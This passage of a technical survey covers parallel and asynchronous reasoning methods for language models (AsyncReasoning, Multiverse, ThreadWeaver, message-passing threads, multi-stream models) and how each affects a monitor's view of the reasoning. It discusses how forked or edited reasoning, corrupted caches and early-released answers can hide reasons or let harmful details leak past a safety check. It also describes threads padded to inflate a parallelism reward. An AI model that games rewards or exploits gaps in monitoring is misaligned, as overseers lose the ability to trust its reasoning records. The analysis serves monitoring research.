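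*Group Think* also presents a programming trace as evidence that threads notice and avoid duplication, but in the trace the third thread states that the fourth has already started on the function for average scores, then writes the same function itself. The second thread assumes the fourth's formula without repeating it, so a reader who saw only the second thread would not know what it had assumed.

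### Thinking and answering at the same time

*Asynchronous Reasoning* (Yakushev, Babina and colleagues, 2025) introduces AsyncReasoning, a method that runs one thread to think in private and another to write the response the user sees. The threads described so far, by contrast, all work on the problem. AsyncReasoning is meant for voice assistants and similar uses, where a model that reasons for minutes before speaking is of little help.

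The cache has blocks for the prompt, the thoughts and the response, and the engine rotates queries as Hogwild! does. The writer reads the prompt, then the thoughts, then the response, which together look like an ordinary reasoning transcript with unfinished thoughts. In the main description, the thinker can also read the response, as if from an earlier conversation turn. But the appendix includes only the prompt and the thoughts in the thinker's view and describes access to the response as a variant. In the reported runs, influence may therefore have flowed mostly from the thinker to the writer.

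A writer that gets ahead of the thoughts has to guess, so after every paragraph of thought, or every 20 tokens if that comes sooner, the software asks the model: "Wait, are my current thoughts enough to write the next paragraph or formula?" It compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token, and if "no" is more likely, the writer pauses. The software then hides the question from the cache so that it doesn't affect the thoughts. Unlike the redundancy question in Hogwild!, this exchange doesn't appear in the reasoning text, so a reader can't tell why the writer paused unless the software logs it.

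Yakushev and colleagues report that the first visible token came up to 80 times sooner and that the total delay was up to 12 times shorter. The system reads the response aloud, and only the seconds without speech count as delay. Both figures match the MMLU-Pro row below, where the first visible token came after 4.2 seconds instead of 347. Some other rows in the paper imply larger factors.

| Model and test | Correct with no reasoning | Correct with a single chain | Correct with AsyncReasoning | Silence, single chain and AsyncReasoning | Passes that added nothing to the response |
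|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, MMLU-Pro | 72% | 79% | 76% | 347 s, 29 s | 2,297, 664 |
| Qwen3-32B, MATH-500 | 84% | 94% | 94% | 650 s, 102 s | 3,760, 1,919 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 20% | 53% | 49% | 1,915 s, 486 s | 11,752, 8,224 |
| Qwen3-8B, ZebraLogic | 26% | 85% | 26% | 744 s, 0.7 s | 5,515, 1 |

The gain looks smaller in the last column, which counts passes that added nothing to the response, than it does in seconds. On MATH-500, the silence is over six times shorter, but the number of these passes only halves. Part of the difference is a real benefit to the user, since the model can think while the system is still speaking. But the single chain also took about 0.17 seconds per pass, compared with about 0.08 for AsyncReasoning, which inflates the gain in seconds.

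The yes-or-no check failed on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Qwen3-8B practically never paused, so the writer finished without waiting for useful thoughts, and accuracy was no better than with no reasoning. Yakushev and colleagues counted such errors only on MATH-500, where the writer answered too early in 31 percent of cases with the smallest model (0.6 billion weights) and never with models of 4 billion or more. The ZebraLogic result suggests that the larger models' reliability doesn't carry over to every task.

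The same design lets a user add information while the model is thinking. Yakushev and colleagues rewrote the MATH-500 problems so that the first part was incomplete or wrong and a second part corrected it. When the software inserted the correction into all three blocks early, accuracy was close to its level when the model had the full problem from the start. The later the correction came, the lower the accuracy was.

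For a monitor, the order of thought and output matters more than speed. A monitor can read a single chain of reasoning before the user sees anything, but AsyncReasoning may already have released part of the response when the thinker identifies a request as dangerous. Yakushev and colleagues tested both methods on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench. Attacks succeeded 12.5 percent of the time with ordinary reasoning and 10 percent with AsyncReasoning. Telling the thinker to check safety first lowered these rates to zero and 0.5 percent, respectively.

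The writer got ahead of the thinker in only one of the 19 classified failures of the default version. In 13, the thinker recalled technical details to judge the danger, and the writer turned those details into an answer. Each thread had a plausible purpose on its own, but harm resulted when the details passed from the thinker to the writer.

The safety check also removed much of the speedup. The median time to the first visible token fell only from 32.3 to 22.2 seconds, because the writer had to wait for the check. Yakushev and colleagues don't regard the check as a guarantee and recommend separate filters on the output that can stop the writer immediately.

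### The cache as a runtime

Yandex Research, whose members worked on both Hogwild! and AsyncReasoning, generalized the two methods in a 2026 essay. The group argues that the KV cache determines which earlier work can affect the next token, in addition to avoiding repeated computation. Software can therefore change what the model computes by changing which blocks a thread can read, without altering the weights or the stored text.

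In this proposal, a block could hold a user's speech, a tool's result or a video frame as easily as a line of reasoning. The essay compares the arrangement to an operating system, with streams of tokens as processes, cache blocks as shared memory and a tool's result as an interrupt. Yandex Research warns against taking the comparison too literally, but it does help show why the text in each block would be only part of the record a monitor needs. The runtime also decides which streams can read a block and from when.

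As a demonstration, the group is building an agent that uses a Qwen3.5 model, without extra training, to play the video game Doom. New frames enter the cache while the model reasons and presses keys, so it can revise a plan before the scene changes too much. The essay gives no scores for the agent, and the evidence for the wider proposal still comes mainly from Hogwild! and AsyncReasoning.

The stated limits include duplicated work and outdated information, and models that learned from sequential text may also misjudge when to wait and when to act. Shared caches complicate batching, memory management and running a model across several machines, and are harder to combine with speculative decoding, a common way to generate a single text faster. Yandex Research is working on an implementation for SGLang, a widely used serving system, and expects that training could later improve how the streams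 coordinate and time their responses.

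## Training a model to fork its reasoning and join the results

Hogwild! and similar methods coordinate a model's threads through prompts, without changing its weights. Other researchers train the model to fork and join its own reasoning. The model writes a marker where the work should split, and the software starts the threads. Without training, models often can't do this on hard problems. In *Parallel-R1*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked a reasoning model with 8 billion weights to write solutions with parallel sections. It followed the format on 83.7 percent of a set of grade-school problems and on none of 17,916 harder ones.

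### Spawn and join on a number game

Pan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models*, started with Countdown, a game in which the player must combine four numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. Their method, Adaptive Parallel Reasoning, gives the model two operations, spawn and join. To spawn threads, the model writes a list of messages, and the software starts one child thread for each message. Each child gets only its own message from the parent's text. To join, the child writes a message back and stops. Once all the children have stopped, the parent continues from its earlier text and their messages.

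Suppose the numbers are 22, 26, 31 and 53 and the target is 27. The parent could send one child to search from 53 − 31 = 22 and another to search from 53 − 26 = 27. The first child can return 22 ÷ 22 = 1 and 26 + 1 = 27. The second has 22, 27 and 31 left and cannot combine all three to make 27, so it returns no solution. The parent's text stays short because the second child's failed attempts never enter it.

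The model was small, with 228 million weights, and had no earlier training on ordinary text. Pan and colleagues first trained it to imitate 500,000 searches that a conventional program had written out with spawn and join. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted problems by itself and training rewarded correct solutions, making the attempts that produced them more likely. For comparison, they trained a second model of the same design on searches written as one text.

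| Limit for both models | Solved with one text | Solved with spawn and join |
|---|---|---|
| About 4,000 tokens of context, after reinforcement learning | 60.0% | 83.4% |
| 20,000 tokens in total, with a vote among seven attempts for the single-text model | 66.6% | 80.1% |
| About 5 seconds per problem | 57.3% | 75.2% |

The context limit applies to each thread separately, so the spawning model could write several times as much text. In the equal-time comparison it also had more hardware, because the child threads ran on up to seven additional GPUs. The comparison at 20,000 total tokens is the fairest, and spawning still led by 13.5 points. With fewer than about 4,000 total tokens, spawning did worse than writing a single text because it used some of them to manage threads.

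Reinforcement learning raised the spawning model's accuracy from 75.5 to 83.4 percent and its average number of child threads from 6.1 to 8.2. When Pan and colleagues made the model use ten child threads, accuracy was 83.2 percent before the training and 83.3 percent after it, so the training had taught the model to search more widely rather than better.

Returning only successes suits Countdown, where a failed branch gives the parent little useful information. In a proof by cases, the parent would need a report that a child had ruled out its case. An empty reply also doesn't show whether the child searched everything or stopped early, so someone checking the run would have to read the child's own text.

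### Map, Process and Reduce in Multiverse

Multiverse, which Yang and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, extends forking to general math and science problems. It follows MapReduce, an established way to split a large computing job over many machines. In the Map stage, the model writes a goal and a numbered outline for each subtask. In the Process stage, it writes one path per outline, in parallel. Each path can attend to the text before the fork and to the outlines, but not to the other paths. In the Reduce stage, the model writes a conclusion and can attend to everything written in the paths.

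The model controls these stages with tags, special tokens that it learns to write in the middle of its reasoning. A shortened trace for the problem about the prime factors of 20!, with only two of the primes, looks like this:

| Stage | Tag | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Map | Parallel, then Goal | Compute the exponents of the primes in 20! |
| Map | Outline 1 | Prime 2 |
| Map | Outline 2 | Prime 3 |
| Process | Path 1 | 10 + 5 + 2 + 1 = 18 |
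| Process, at the same time | Path 2 | 6 + 2 = 8 |
| Reduce | Conclusion | The exponents are 18 and 8 |

Path 1 adds up the multiples of 2, 4, 8 and 16 among the numbers from 1 to 20, and Path 2 does the same for 3 and 9. A closing tag then ends the block, and the model continues in a single text. A path can also contain its own block.

The full problem asks how many fractions between 0 and 1, in lowest terms, have a numerator and denominator whose product is 20!. Each of the eight primes up to 20 must divide only the numerator or only the denominator, which gives 2⁸ = 256 fractions. Half of them are below 1, so the answer is 128. The exponents of the primes don't affect this count, so the fork sped up an unnecessary step, carried over from the sequential chain that the trace comes from.

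Yang and colleagues made their training examples by having Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite such chains in five steps:

1. Gemini breaks the chain into steps, splits the complex ones into substeps and summarizes each in a short label.
2. It looks for neighboring steps, or groups of steps, that don't depend on one another.
3. It rearranges the labels into a structure with tags around the parallel parts.
4. It copies the original text of each step back into the structure.
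5. It adds a goal, outlines and a conclusion to each block, and edits the paths so that none of them mentions another.

An automatic check after the fourth step rejects texts that differ too much from the original, and another after the fifth rejects those with badly formed tags. Gemini redoes the rejected examples until they pass. This process produced 1,000 examples.

The fifth step raises a problem for anyone reading the reasoning. Gemini has to remove words such as "similarly" and "alternatively", which show that one path follows from another. But the original model wrote the second path after seeing the first. If it chose a good method for the second case because another method had just failed on the first, the edited path may give no reason for the choice, even though the choice still depends on that failure. A model that learns from such examples might also learn to leave out its reasons,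 though Yang and colleagues didn't test for this.

### Keeping the paths apart and stitching them together

In a training example, the paths come one after another, so an ordinary causal mask would let tokens in the second path attend to the first. Multiverse's mask blocks this, and the training software can still process the whole example in one pass. All paths also start at the same position. Suppose the text before the fork ends at position 999 and three paths have 300, 500 and 400 tokens. They occupy positions 1,000 to 1,299, 1,000 to 1,499 and 1,000 to 1,399. The conclusion starts at 1,500, after the longest path, so that no earlier token has a later position. It can attend to every token in all three paths, including those that share a position.

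The engine has to produce the same arrangement when the model runs. Yang and colleagues built theirs on SGLang. When the model writes the Parallel tag, the engine counts the outlines that follow and starts that many paths, which share one stored cache for the text before the fork. A path that finishes early waits for the rest. The engine then makes a new sequence by listing where the keys and values of the shared text and each path are in memory, without copying or recomputing them. The model reads the Conclusion tag at the end of this combined cache and continues.

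Yang and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has 32 billion weights, and trained it for three hours on eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. They began with sequential examples and gradually replaced them with parallel ones. As a control, they trained the same starting model on the same reasoning without the tags, goals and conclusions. They also tested Multiverse without the words "in parallel" in its prompt.

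| Test | Sequential control | Multiverse-32B | Multiverse-32B, no "in parallel" in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 54.6% | 53.8% | 52.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 45.0% | 45.8% | 44.2% |
| MATH-500 | 92.8% | 91.8% | 92.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 61.6% | 60.7% | 63.6% |

Each AIME score averages eight attempts at each of 30 problems, or 240 attempts. Multiverse got about two more attempts right than the control on one score and about two fewer on the other. Learning to fork therefore reduced the model's accuracy little, if at all.

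The gain in speed was also small for most problems. In the range that covers most examples, Multiverse generated each token 18.5 percent faster on average. It was up to twice as fast per token, but only on the few examples with the most parallel text. These figures don't measure the time to an answer. A test with a fixed budget comes closer to what a user would notice. With the longest sequence capped at lengths from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, Multiverse did about 2.2 percent better than the control on GPQA Diamond and 1.5 percent better on MATH-500.

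The speed-up held when the GPU served up to 128 texts at once, with outputs of 4,000 tokens. This is some evidence that it would hold on busy servers, although long contexts would be a harder test. The *Multiverse-32B* weights are public on Hugging Face, and other researchers have since tested both the model and its engine.

### Reading the threads again in ThreadWeaver

Researchers at Meta and Berkeley released *ThreadWeaver* in December 2025. Its tags are much like those of Multiverse, but it allows only one level of forking and needs no changes to the engine. A small program called the orchestrator sits between the user and the engine and sends ordinary text-completion requests. It lets the model write until the outlines end, then sends one request per outline, each with the text so far and the number of the thread to write. When all the threads have finished, the orchestrator joins their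 texts in order, adds the closing tag and sends everything back as a new prompt, from which the model continues writing.

The training examples have to match these requests. Consider a run with two threads. The model writes the outlines from the question, each thread from the question and outlines, and the conclusion from all of these plus both threads. Training on four separate texts would process the question four times. *ThreadWeaver* instead merges them into a prefix tree, in which texts share a branch for as long as they are identical:

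- The question and outlines form the trunk.
- One branch continues with thread 1, then a copy of thread 2, then the conclusion.
- Another branch continues from the outlines straight to thread 2.

Thread 2 appears twice because the model writes it without seeing thread 1 but later reads it after thread 1. The software lays the tree out as one sequence, with a mask that lets each token attend only to the tokens on its path back to the root. The model learns to write thread 2 from the copy that follows the outlines, and the other copy only provides context for the conclusion. Only training needs this mask, because separate requests keep the threads apart at run time. The training examples also include each complete text in its normal order, so the model can write everything in sequence if an operator turns the orchestrator off.

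GPT-5 created the first 959 training examples by rewriting reasoning chains from Qwen3-8B, the model being trained. One step checks for leftover references between threads, but it compares each thread with only the first and last five lines of the previous one, so it could miss a reference to something in the middle. The *ThreadWeaver* team found that GPT-5, which could see the whole solution, sometimes skipped steps that the smaller model needed. They therefore had the trained model attempt about 53,000 problems, then trained it again on 17,491 of its runs that had correct answers and well-formed tags, before a final stage of reinforcement learning.

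Qwen3-8B kept more of its accuracy when the training examples came from its own reasoning, as the 959 examples did. It solved 76.0 percent of AIME 2024 before training and 74.5 percent after training on them. After training on about 1,000 Multiverse examples, which came from DeepSeek R1's reasoning chains, it solved 62.2 percent.

The table compares the finished model with a Qwen3-8B that had the same reinforcement learning but reasons in sequence. Token counts are in thousands.

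| Test | Accuracy, sequential | Accuracy, ThreadWeaver | Tokens, sequential | Critical path, ThreadWeaver | All tokens, ThreadWeaver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 78.3% | 79.9% | 19.4 | 16.9 | 21.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 61.6% | 60.5% | 24.6 | 24.0 | 27.3 |
| AMC 2023 | 92.6% | 92.3% | 13.8 | 12.0 | 15.0 |
| MATH-500 | 91.8% | 91.4% | 7.2 | 6.4 | 7.7 |
| Minerva Math | 43.9% | 43.7% | 10.6 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
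| OlympiadBench | 65.0% | 63.5% | 15.2 | 12.8 | 15.5 |

On average, *ThreadWeaver* was 71.9 percent accurate, compared with 72.2 percent for the sequential model, and its critical path was 13 percent shorter than the sequential model's text. The speed-up was largest on Minerva Math, mostly because *ThreadWeaver* wrote 2,200 fewer tokens there in total. Running threads in parallel saved only another 1,100. On the other five tests, *ThreadWeaver* wrote more tokens than the sequential model, so the whole gain came from parallel threads.

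On AIME 2024, only 72.4 percent of the finished model's runs had well-formed blocks, so the tags are not a fully reliable guide to the reasoning. In the rest, the model usually reached its token limit or stopped before closing a block. These runs could still count as correct, because only the final answer is graded, but a monitor that uses the tags to separate the threads would need a way to handle them.

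The outlines can also mislead a reader about what each thread does. In one published example, the model was asked how many zeros 42! ends with. The outlines assigned the calculation to one thread and a test of the method on smaller factorials to another, but *ThreadWeaver* reports that both threads did both jobs. The answer was right, but the fork saved no work.

### Comparing the joins

| | Returned messages (Pan and colleagues) | Stitched cache (Multiverse) | Text read again (ThreadWeaver) |
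|---|---|---|---|
| Extra computation | Reading the messages | Almost none | Reading every thread after the first |
| Main weakness | A child may leave out something important | Memory errors in a modified engine | Delays from extra requests, especially with many short threads |
| What the conclusion can attend to | Only what the children returned | Every token, as each path computed it alone | Every token, with later threads recomputed in view of earlier ones |

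Reading the threads again takes little time. In *ThreadWeaver*'s self-generated training examples, a block has an average of 2.46 threads of 969 tokens each. The engine can usually reuse the first thread's cache, which leaves about 1,400 tokens to process. An H100 could in theory read these in parallel in the time it takes to write five tokens. Stitching the caches saves this time, but the saving is negligible compared with the time needed to write threads of almost a thousand tokens. It would matter more on a busy server.

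Stitching is also more fragile. Xie and Lian explain that the conclusion relies on cache entries from earlier requests, and the engine may delete these to make room for another user before the conclusion can use them. They report that Yang and colleagues had to limit the number of requests their engine handled at once. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Native Parallel Reasoner*, found more faults when they used the Multiverse engine for large-scale training. The engine sometimes released the same piece of memory twice, which corrupted the text's stored keys and values. It counted only the longest path toward the token limit, so runs could far exceed it. Some arrangements of tags put the engine into an undefined state.

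Wu and colleagues fixed these faults in their own version, but the memory error matters to anyone who monitors such a system. If the cache is corrupted, the model may be attending to something other than the text in the log, and the transcript would still look normal. Having the model read the text again avoids this risk, because the prompt for the conclusion is plain text that the orchestrator can save before sending it.

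The two joins also give the model different keys and values to use when it writes the conclusion, even when the threads' text is identical. Suppose thread 1 derives x = 4 and thread 2 assumes x = 5. A stitched cache keeps the keys and values that the model computed for thread 2 without access to thread 1, so the model can detect the conflict only when it writes the conclusion. If the engine processes the text again, it recomputes thread 2 with thread 1 in context, and the conflict can already affect the representation of "x = 5". Recomputing could do harm in Hogwild!, where each thread had access to the others' text during generation, but here the threads were isolated, so recomputing only adds context.

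Xie and Lian argue that a model needs more extensive training to work with a stitched cache, because the cache's overlapping positions and isolated paths are unlike anything in the model's original training. The published results offer little support for this. Multiverse matched its sequential control after three hours of training on 1,000 examples, while ThreadWeaver used many more examples as well as reinforcement learning. But the two started from different models, so their training requirements are hard to compare.

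Zheng and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison of masked and ordinary attention. They trained one version of a 4-billion-weight model with a mask like Multiverse's and another with ordinary attention, which lets later paths read earlier ones. With similar training, the two versions averaged 47.1 and 46.6 percent on four math tests. Another round of reinforcement learning on easy problems raised the version with ordinary attention to 48.9 percent but lowered the masked one to 38.5. The mask didn't lower scores by itself, but it seems to have made the model more sensitive to how it was trained.

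### Rewarding useful forks

A model trained by imitation learns how to write a fork but not when one is worthwhile, so several teams add a reward for parallel reasoning. Xie and Lian explain why the obvious rewards fail. Rewarding the number of threads encourages many short, useless ones, and a fixed bonus for any correctly formed fork encourages forks that the problem doesn't need.

*ThreadWeaver* rewards the share of the text that lies off the critical path:

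$$\eta=1-\frac{L_{\text{critical}}}{L_{\text{total}}}$$

A correct answer scores 1 point plus a bonus of half of η, capped at 0.2. A wrong answer scores 0, however well the model divided the work. If a run has 1,500 tokens and a critical path of 800, η is 0.47. Half of that is about 0.23, so the bonus is capped at 0.2.

A model can still raise η without saving time, by padding its shorter threads. *ThreadWeaver* reports no clear sign of this in its finished model, but one of its experiments gave results consistent with padding. The usual form of this training compares several attempts at a problem and divides the differences in reward by their spread. When all the attempts are correct, only their small bonuses differ, and the division magnifies those differences. On AIME 2024, the model wrote 30,100 tokens per problem with the division and 21,100 without it. The division also raised η from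 0.20 to 0.38, although the critical path was longer and accuracy was 5 points lower. The finished model was trained without it. Zhang and colleagues add a penalty for a long critical path, and padding the shorter threads can't reduce that penalty.

Zheng and colleagues alternate between two rewards. In 80 percent of the training steps, the reward depends only on accuracy. In the others, a correct answer earns 1.2 points if it contains a fork and 1 point if it doesn't. With this method, 63 percent of answers had parallel structure, compared with 13.6 percent when only accuracy was rewarded. Average accuracy was almost the same, at 46.8 percent with alternating rewards and 47.1 percent with the accuracy reward alone. Rewarding forks throughout training raised the share of answers with parallel structure to 80.3 percent but lowered the score on AMC 2023 from 69.7 to 59.4.

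When Zheng and colleagues stopped rewarding forks after 200 training steps, the model gradually returned to writing sequentially, while its accuracy on AIME 2025 rose to a peak of 25.6 percent. They conclude that forking temporarily during training can help a model practice trying different approaches, even if the final model rarely forks.

They also found that forks moved toward the end of the text as training went on. Early in training, the model used forks to look for a solution, and later it used them to check one it had already found. A late check can make an answer more reliable, but the answer takes longer to arrive. When the fork comes late, most of the reasoning behind the answer is in the sequential text before it.

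### Training a model never to fall back

Wu and colleagues consider it a failure when a model returns to sequential writing, and they try to eliminate it. They found that Multiverse-32B forked on only 46 to 76 percent of problems, depending on the test, while their Native Parallel Reasoner forked on every problem in all eight tests. Their model uses the same kind of mask and stitched cache as Multiverse, but it learns from its own attempts instead of a stronger model's.

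Training has three stages. The first uses reinforcement learning to teach a 4-billion-parameter model to write plans, steps and a summary in the right format, as one sequential text. The second keeps the attempts with correct answers and valid formatting, and uses them to train a fresh copy of the model with the mask in place. The third applies reinforcement learning with true parallel threads. Requiring the parallel format from the start, instead of introducing it gradually, lowered the score on AIME 2025 from 47.5 to 17.5 percent.

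The third stage rewards only accuracy. The model keeps forking because the software removes every attempt that breaks the parallel format before the model can learn from it. Wu and colleagues also changed a common safeguard that limits how much a single token can contribute to an update, because the safeguard suppressed learning on the tags. The 100 percent figure therefore results largely from the training rules. It also includes any answer that contains some parallel reasoning, so it doesn't measure how much of the work the model divided or whether dividing it was useful.

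Training Qwen3-4B-Instruct to fork raised its average score over the eight tests from 63.7 to 65.0 percent, whereas sequential training on the same problems lowered it to 62.0. The headline gain of 24.5 points comes from a weaker starting model. Wu and colleagues report no sequential version of that model, so it is unclear how much of the gain is due to forking. Before the final stage, training on their self-generated examples gave an average of 59.0 percent, compared with 50.1 for Multiverse's examples. This agrees with ThreadWeaver's finding that a model learns to fork more easily from its own reasoning, although the two sets of examples also covered different problems.

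The reported speed-up is between 2.9 and 4.6 times, much higher than for Multiverse or ThreadWeaver. It compares how many tokens the models generate per second, which on AIME 2025 was 2,980 for the parallel model and 647 for the sequential one. A model that always forks will do well on this measure even when its threads repeat one another and save no time, as ThreadWeaver's did on the 42! problem.

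## Letting trained threads exchange information while they run

In most fork-join systems, a thread that finds something useful can share it only at the join. Two designs from 2026 train a model to share information earlier. In Message Passing Language Models (Liu and colleagues, Carnegie Mellon University, July 2026), a thread writes messages to particular threads. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (Su, Yang and colleagues, May 2026) lets every thread attend to whatever the others have already written, so no thread needs to send anything. A reader can see the messages in the text, but not what a thread took from the others through attention.

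### Four commands

A message-passing model controls its threads by writing four commands. They follow MPI, a long-established standard for exchanging data between processors.

| Command | What the model writes | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Spawn | IDs for new threads, and a prompt | Starts one thread per ID with that prompt |
| Send | IDs of the recipients, and a message | Delivers the message while the sender keeps writing |
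| Receive | IDs of threads to wait for | Pauses the thread until their messages arrive, then adds them to its text |
| Stop | Only the command | Ends the thread for good |

A small controller watches for these commands and passes everything else to an ordinary serving engine. It doesn't connect the threads' caches, so a thread can attend only to its own prompt, its own text and the messages it has received.

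A child thread in a fork-join system usually returns one report and ends. Here a thread can receive several messages and build on its earlier work. If its text gets too long, it can also respawn itself with a short summary as its new prompt.

A thread that waits for messages from several others can continue after the first message or only after the last. Liu and colleagues mostly made threads wait for all the messages. When the researchers added random delays to 100 small puzzles, continuing after the first message was faster on 76. Waiting can help on some puzzles because a thread that receives more information at once may need fewer rounds.

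### One cell of a Sudoku

The main test was Sudoku. For a 9 × 9 puzzle, the parent spawns 81 threads, one per cell, and gives each the starting grid. A thread that can't yet determine its cell's value waits for messages from the threads of neighboring cells, which can't contain the same value. Each cell has 20 neighbors: 8 in its row, 8 in its column and 4 more in its 3 × 3 box.

Thread 42 handles the cell in the fifth row and sixth column. In the published trace, it first writes that the cell is empty and could hold any digit from 1 to 9. It then writes a receive command, and four messages arrive: a 1 from thread 6, a 7 from thread 31, a 2 from thread 32 and an 8 from thread 78. The thread writes that its neighbors have sent every digit except 5, so the cell's value must be 5. It sends the 5 to the parent and all 20 neighbors and stops. Once every thread has stopped, the parent combines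 the values into the finished grid.

The four messages in the trace account for only four of the eight digits that thread 42 rules out, probably because the trace was shortened for print. A reader could check such a run by matching every digit that a thread rules out to a message or to the starting grid. If a digit has no such source, either the record has a gap or the model has made a mistake.

### How much text one thread has to hold

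Liu and colleagues also calculated how long the longest context gets under each arrangement. Suppose N workers take T rounds to do the work. In each round, a worker needs an M-token message from each of k other workers and writes W tokens of its own reasoning. They assume that W grows in proportion to kM, the number of tokens the worker reads.

If one thread does everything, its text contains every worker's reasoning and message from every round, or TN(W + M) tokens. In a fork-join system, the workers start afresh each round, but the parent keeps all N messages from all T rounds. With message passing, a worker keeps only its own reasoning and its neighbors' messages, or about T(W + kM) tokens. The table leaves out constant factors and uses 10 rounds, 81 workers, 20 neighbors and 50-token messages.

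| Arrangement | Longest context grows with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One text | TNkM | 10 × 81 × 20 × 50 = 810,000 tokens |
| Fork and join | TNM | 10 × 81 × 50 = 40,500 tokens |
| Message passing | TkM | 10 × 20 × 50 = 10,000 tokens |

The constants matter in practice, since a worker that writes as much as it reads would hold about 20,000 tokens rather than 10,000. The advantage over fork and join is a factor of N/k, about four here, and it disappears if every worker has to read from all the others.

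The general bound also leaves out the parent, which reads one message from each worker at the end. These messages total only 4,050 tokens in the example, but with more than 200 workers they would exceed the 10,000 tokens that a worker holds. A separate analysis of Sudoku does count the parent, and message passing still does better.

The bound applies to the longest single context, not the total amount of text. Eighty-one workers with 10,000 tokens each hold 810,000 tokens in total, the same as the single text. Message passing makes the work fit into the model's context, but someone checking all of it could have just as much to read.

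Measurements on Sudoku agreed with the general pattern. The length of the longest context grew roughly as the number of cells to the power 1.1 with message passing and 1.8 with the other two arrangements, so doubling the number of cells would multiply that length by about 2.1 and 3.5 respectively.

### Accuracy on larger grids

Liu and colleagues taught the models this way of solving a Sudoku. They wrote a Python program that simulated threads following one fixed algorithm, which repeatedly fills in any cell that has only one possible value. They then fine-tuned a model with 0.6 billion weights to reproduce the simulated traces, using 1,000 puzzles of each size. The algorithm can solve all the puzzles, including the 200 of each size used for testing.

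| Grid | Message passing | Fork and join | One text | GPT-5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| 9 × 9 | 100% | 93% | Training not feasible | 100% |
| 16 × 16 | 92% | Training not feasible | Training not feasible | 45% |
| 25 × 25 | 72% | Training not feasible | Training not feasible | 20% |

On the 9 × 9 grid, message passing took 15 seconds per puzzle, compared with 60 seconds for fork and join. A 25 × 25 puzzle took about 17 minutes. Respawning every ten rounds reduced the time by 11 percent on 16 × 16 grids and 36 percent on 25 × 25 grids.

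The comparison with GPT-5 Pro is much weaker evidence than the comparison with fork and join. GPT-5 Pro dates from 2025, so its scores don't show what current models can do. It attempted only 20 puzzles of each size, without tools, and had to find its own method, while the small model had learned a procedure guaranteed to work. Liu and colleagues say they don't intend the comparison as a direct contest. An ordinary program could also solve all of these puzzles, as the one that produced the training traces did.

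The results support the claim that a very small model can carry out a long procedure across hundreds of threads when the training traces specify which threads write to which. In open-ended work, a thread has to decide which other threads need its result and when. Liu and colleagues call this a key limitation and expect that such tasks may need careful prompting or more training.

### Stopping a search early

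The second test was 3-SAT, the logic problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. Each condition involves up to three variables, as in "A or B or not C". A thread first fills in any values that the conditions force. If that doesn't settle the problem, it picks a variable and spawns two threads, one assuming the variable is true and the other assuming it is false.

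One child's success is enough here, so when a child reports a solution, its parent immediately reports to the thread above and stops, and the controller ends every thread below the parent. If the conditions have no solution, early stopping saves nothing, because both branches have to fail before the parent can report failure.

Liu and colleagues tested problems with 8 to 20 variables, again after training on simulated traces. Message passing was faster than fork and join at every size, and the difference was largest when one branch needed much more work than the other. Accuracy was almost the same, with averages of 91.6 and 91.1 percent across the 13 sizes. The single-text model ran out of context above 12 variables.

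In the published trace, the child's whole message to the root is "SAT.", meaning that a solution exists. The message doesn't include the solution, so anyone checking the root's answer has to read the child's text too. The root's trace marks the other branch as cut off early, but that branch's own trace ends with a report to the root that a solution exists.

### Messages without training

The test on long documents used prompting alone, on LongBench-v2, a set of 503 multiple-choice questions about texts of 8,000 to 2 million words. The parent divides the text among threads, and each one sends back a short summary of its part. The parent can then send particular threads further questions, because they still have their parts in context.

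The baseline was Recursive Language Models, a fork-join system whose threads keep nothing after they report. With the model Qwen3-30B-A3B, message passing answered 37.8 percent of the questions correctly in an average of 61 seconds, while the baseline answered 29.7 percent correctly in 106 seconds. With the newer Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, accuracy was nearly equal, at 46.5 and 46.7 percent, but message passing took 102 seconds and the baseline took 224.

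With the newer model, the two systems have equal averages, but their scores differ widely by type of material. Message passing scored 47 percent against fork-join's 40 on questions that draw on several documents, but 28 against 52 on code repositories and 39 against 67 on tables and other structured data. Fork-join threads can write code to search their material, which may explain their higher scores on code and structured data. Being able to ask a thread a second question seems to save time more reliably than it improves answers.

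### One token in every column

Su and colleagues arrange a conversation as a table. Each column is a stream with its own role, such as the user's words, the model's private thinking or its answer. Each row is one forward pass, in which the model writes one token in every output column. The input columns fill as the user types or a document arrives. A dash fills any cell that has no content.

In one invented example, a user is describing how they mixed bleach with an ammonia-based cleaner. These are five of its rows:

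| Row | User | Thinking | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | bleach | person | – |
| 4 | with | bleach | – |
| 6 | ammonia | mixing | – |
| 7 | -based | TOXIC | – |
| 14 | stain | person | STOP |

The word "bleach" appears in the thinking column one row after the user writes it, and "TOXIC" comes one row after "ammonia". The answer column stays empty until row 14, when the model interrupts the user. A real 27-billion-parameter model trained in this format switched tasks within a few rows when a user who had asked for an essay about caffeine and sleep asked for a haiku about a cat instead.

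If there are H streams and y with the labels h and t is the token in column h and row t, the probability of the whole table is:

$$p\left(y^{(1)},\ldots,y^{(H)}\right)=\prod_{h=1}^{H}\prod_{t=1}^{T_h}p\left(y_t^{(h)}\mid y_{<t}^{(1)},\ldots,y_{<t}^{(H)}\right)$$

Each token depends on all earlier rows of all columns. With three streams, one per column, a token in row 10 can depend on 27 earlier tokens, 9 from each column. It can't depend on the other two tokens in row 10, because the model chooses all three at the same time.

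The attention mask applies the same rule, so a token can attend only to tokens in earlier rows. For speed, the training software places the tokens in one long sequence, row by row, and uses an ordinary causal mask, which also lets a token attend to tokens on its left in the same row. Su and colleagues consider this leak harmless because those tokens are not ones the model still has to predict. To know exactly what a token could draw on, a reader would still need to know which mask the software used.

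Positions in every column start from zero, so tokens in the same row have the same rotary position. The model adds a learned vector to each token to identify its column.

### Training data for simultaneous text

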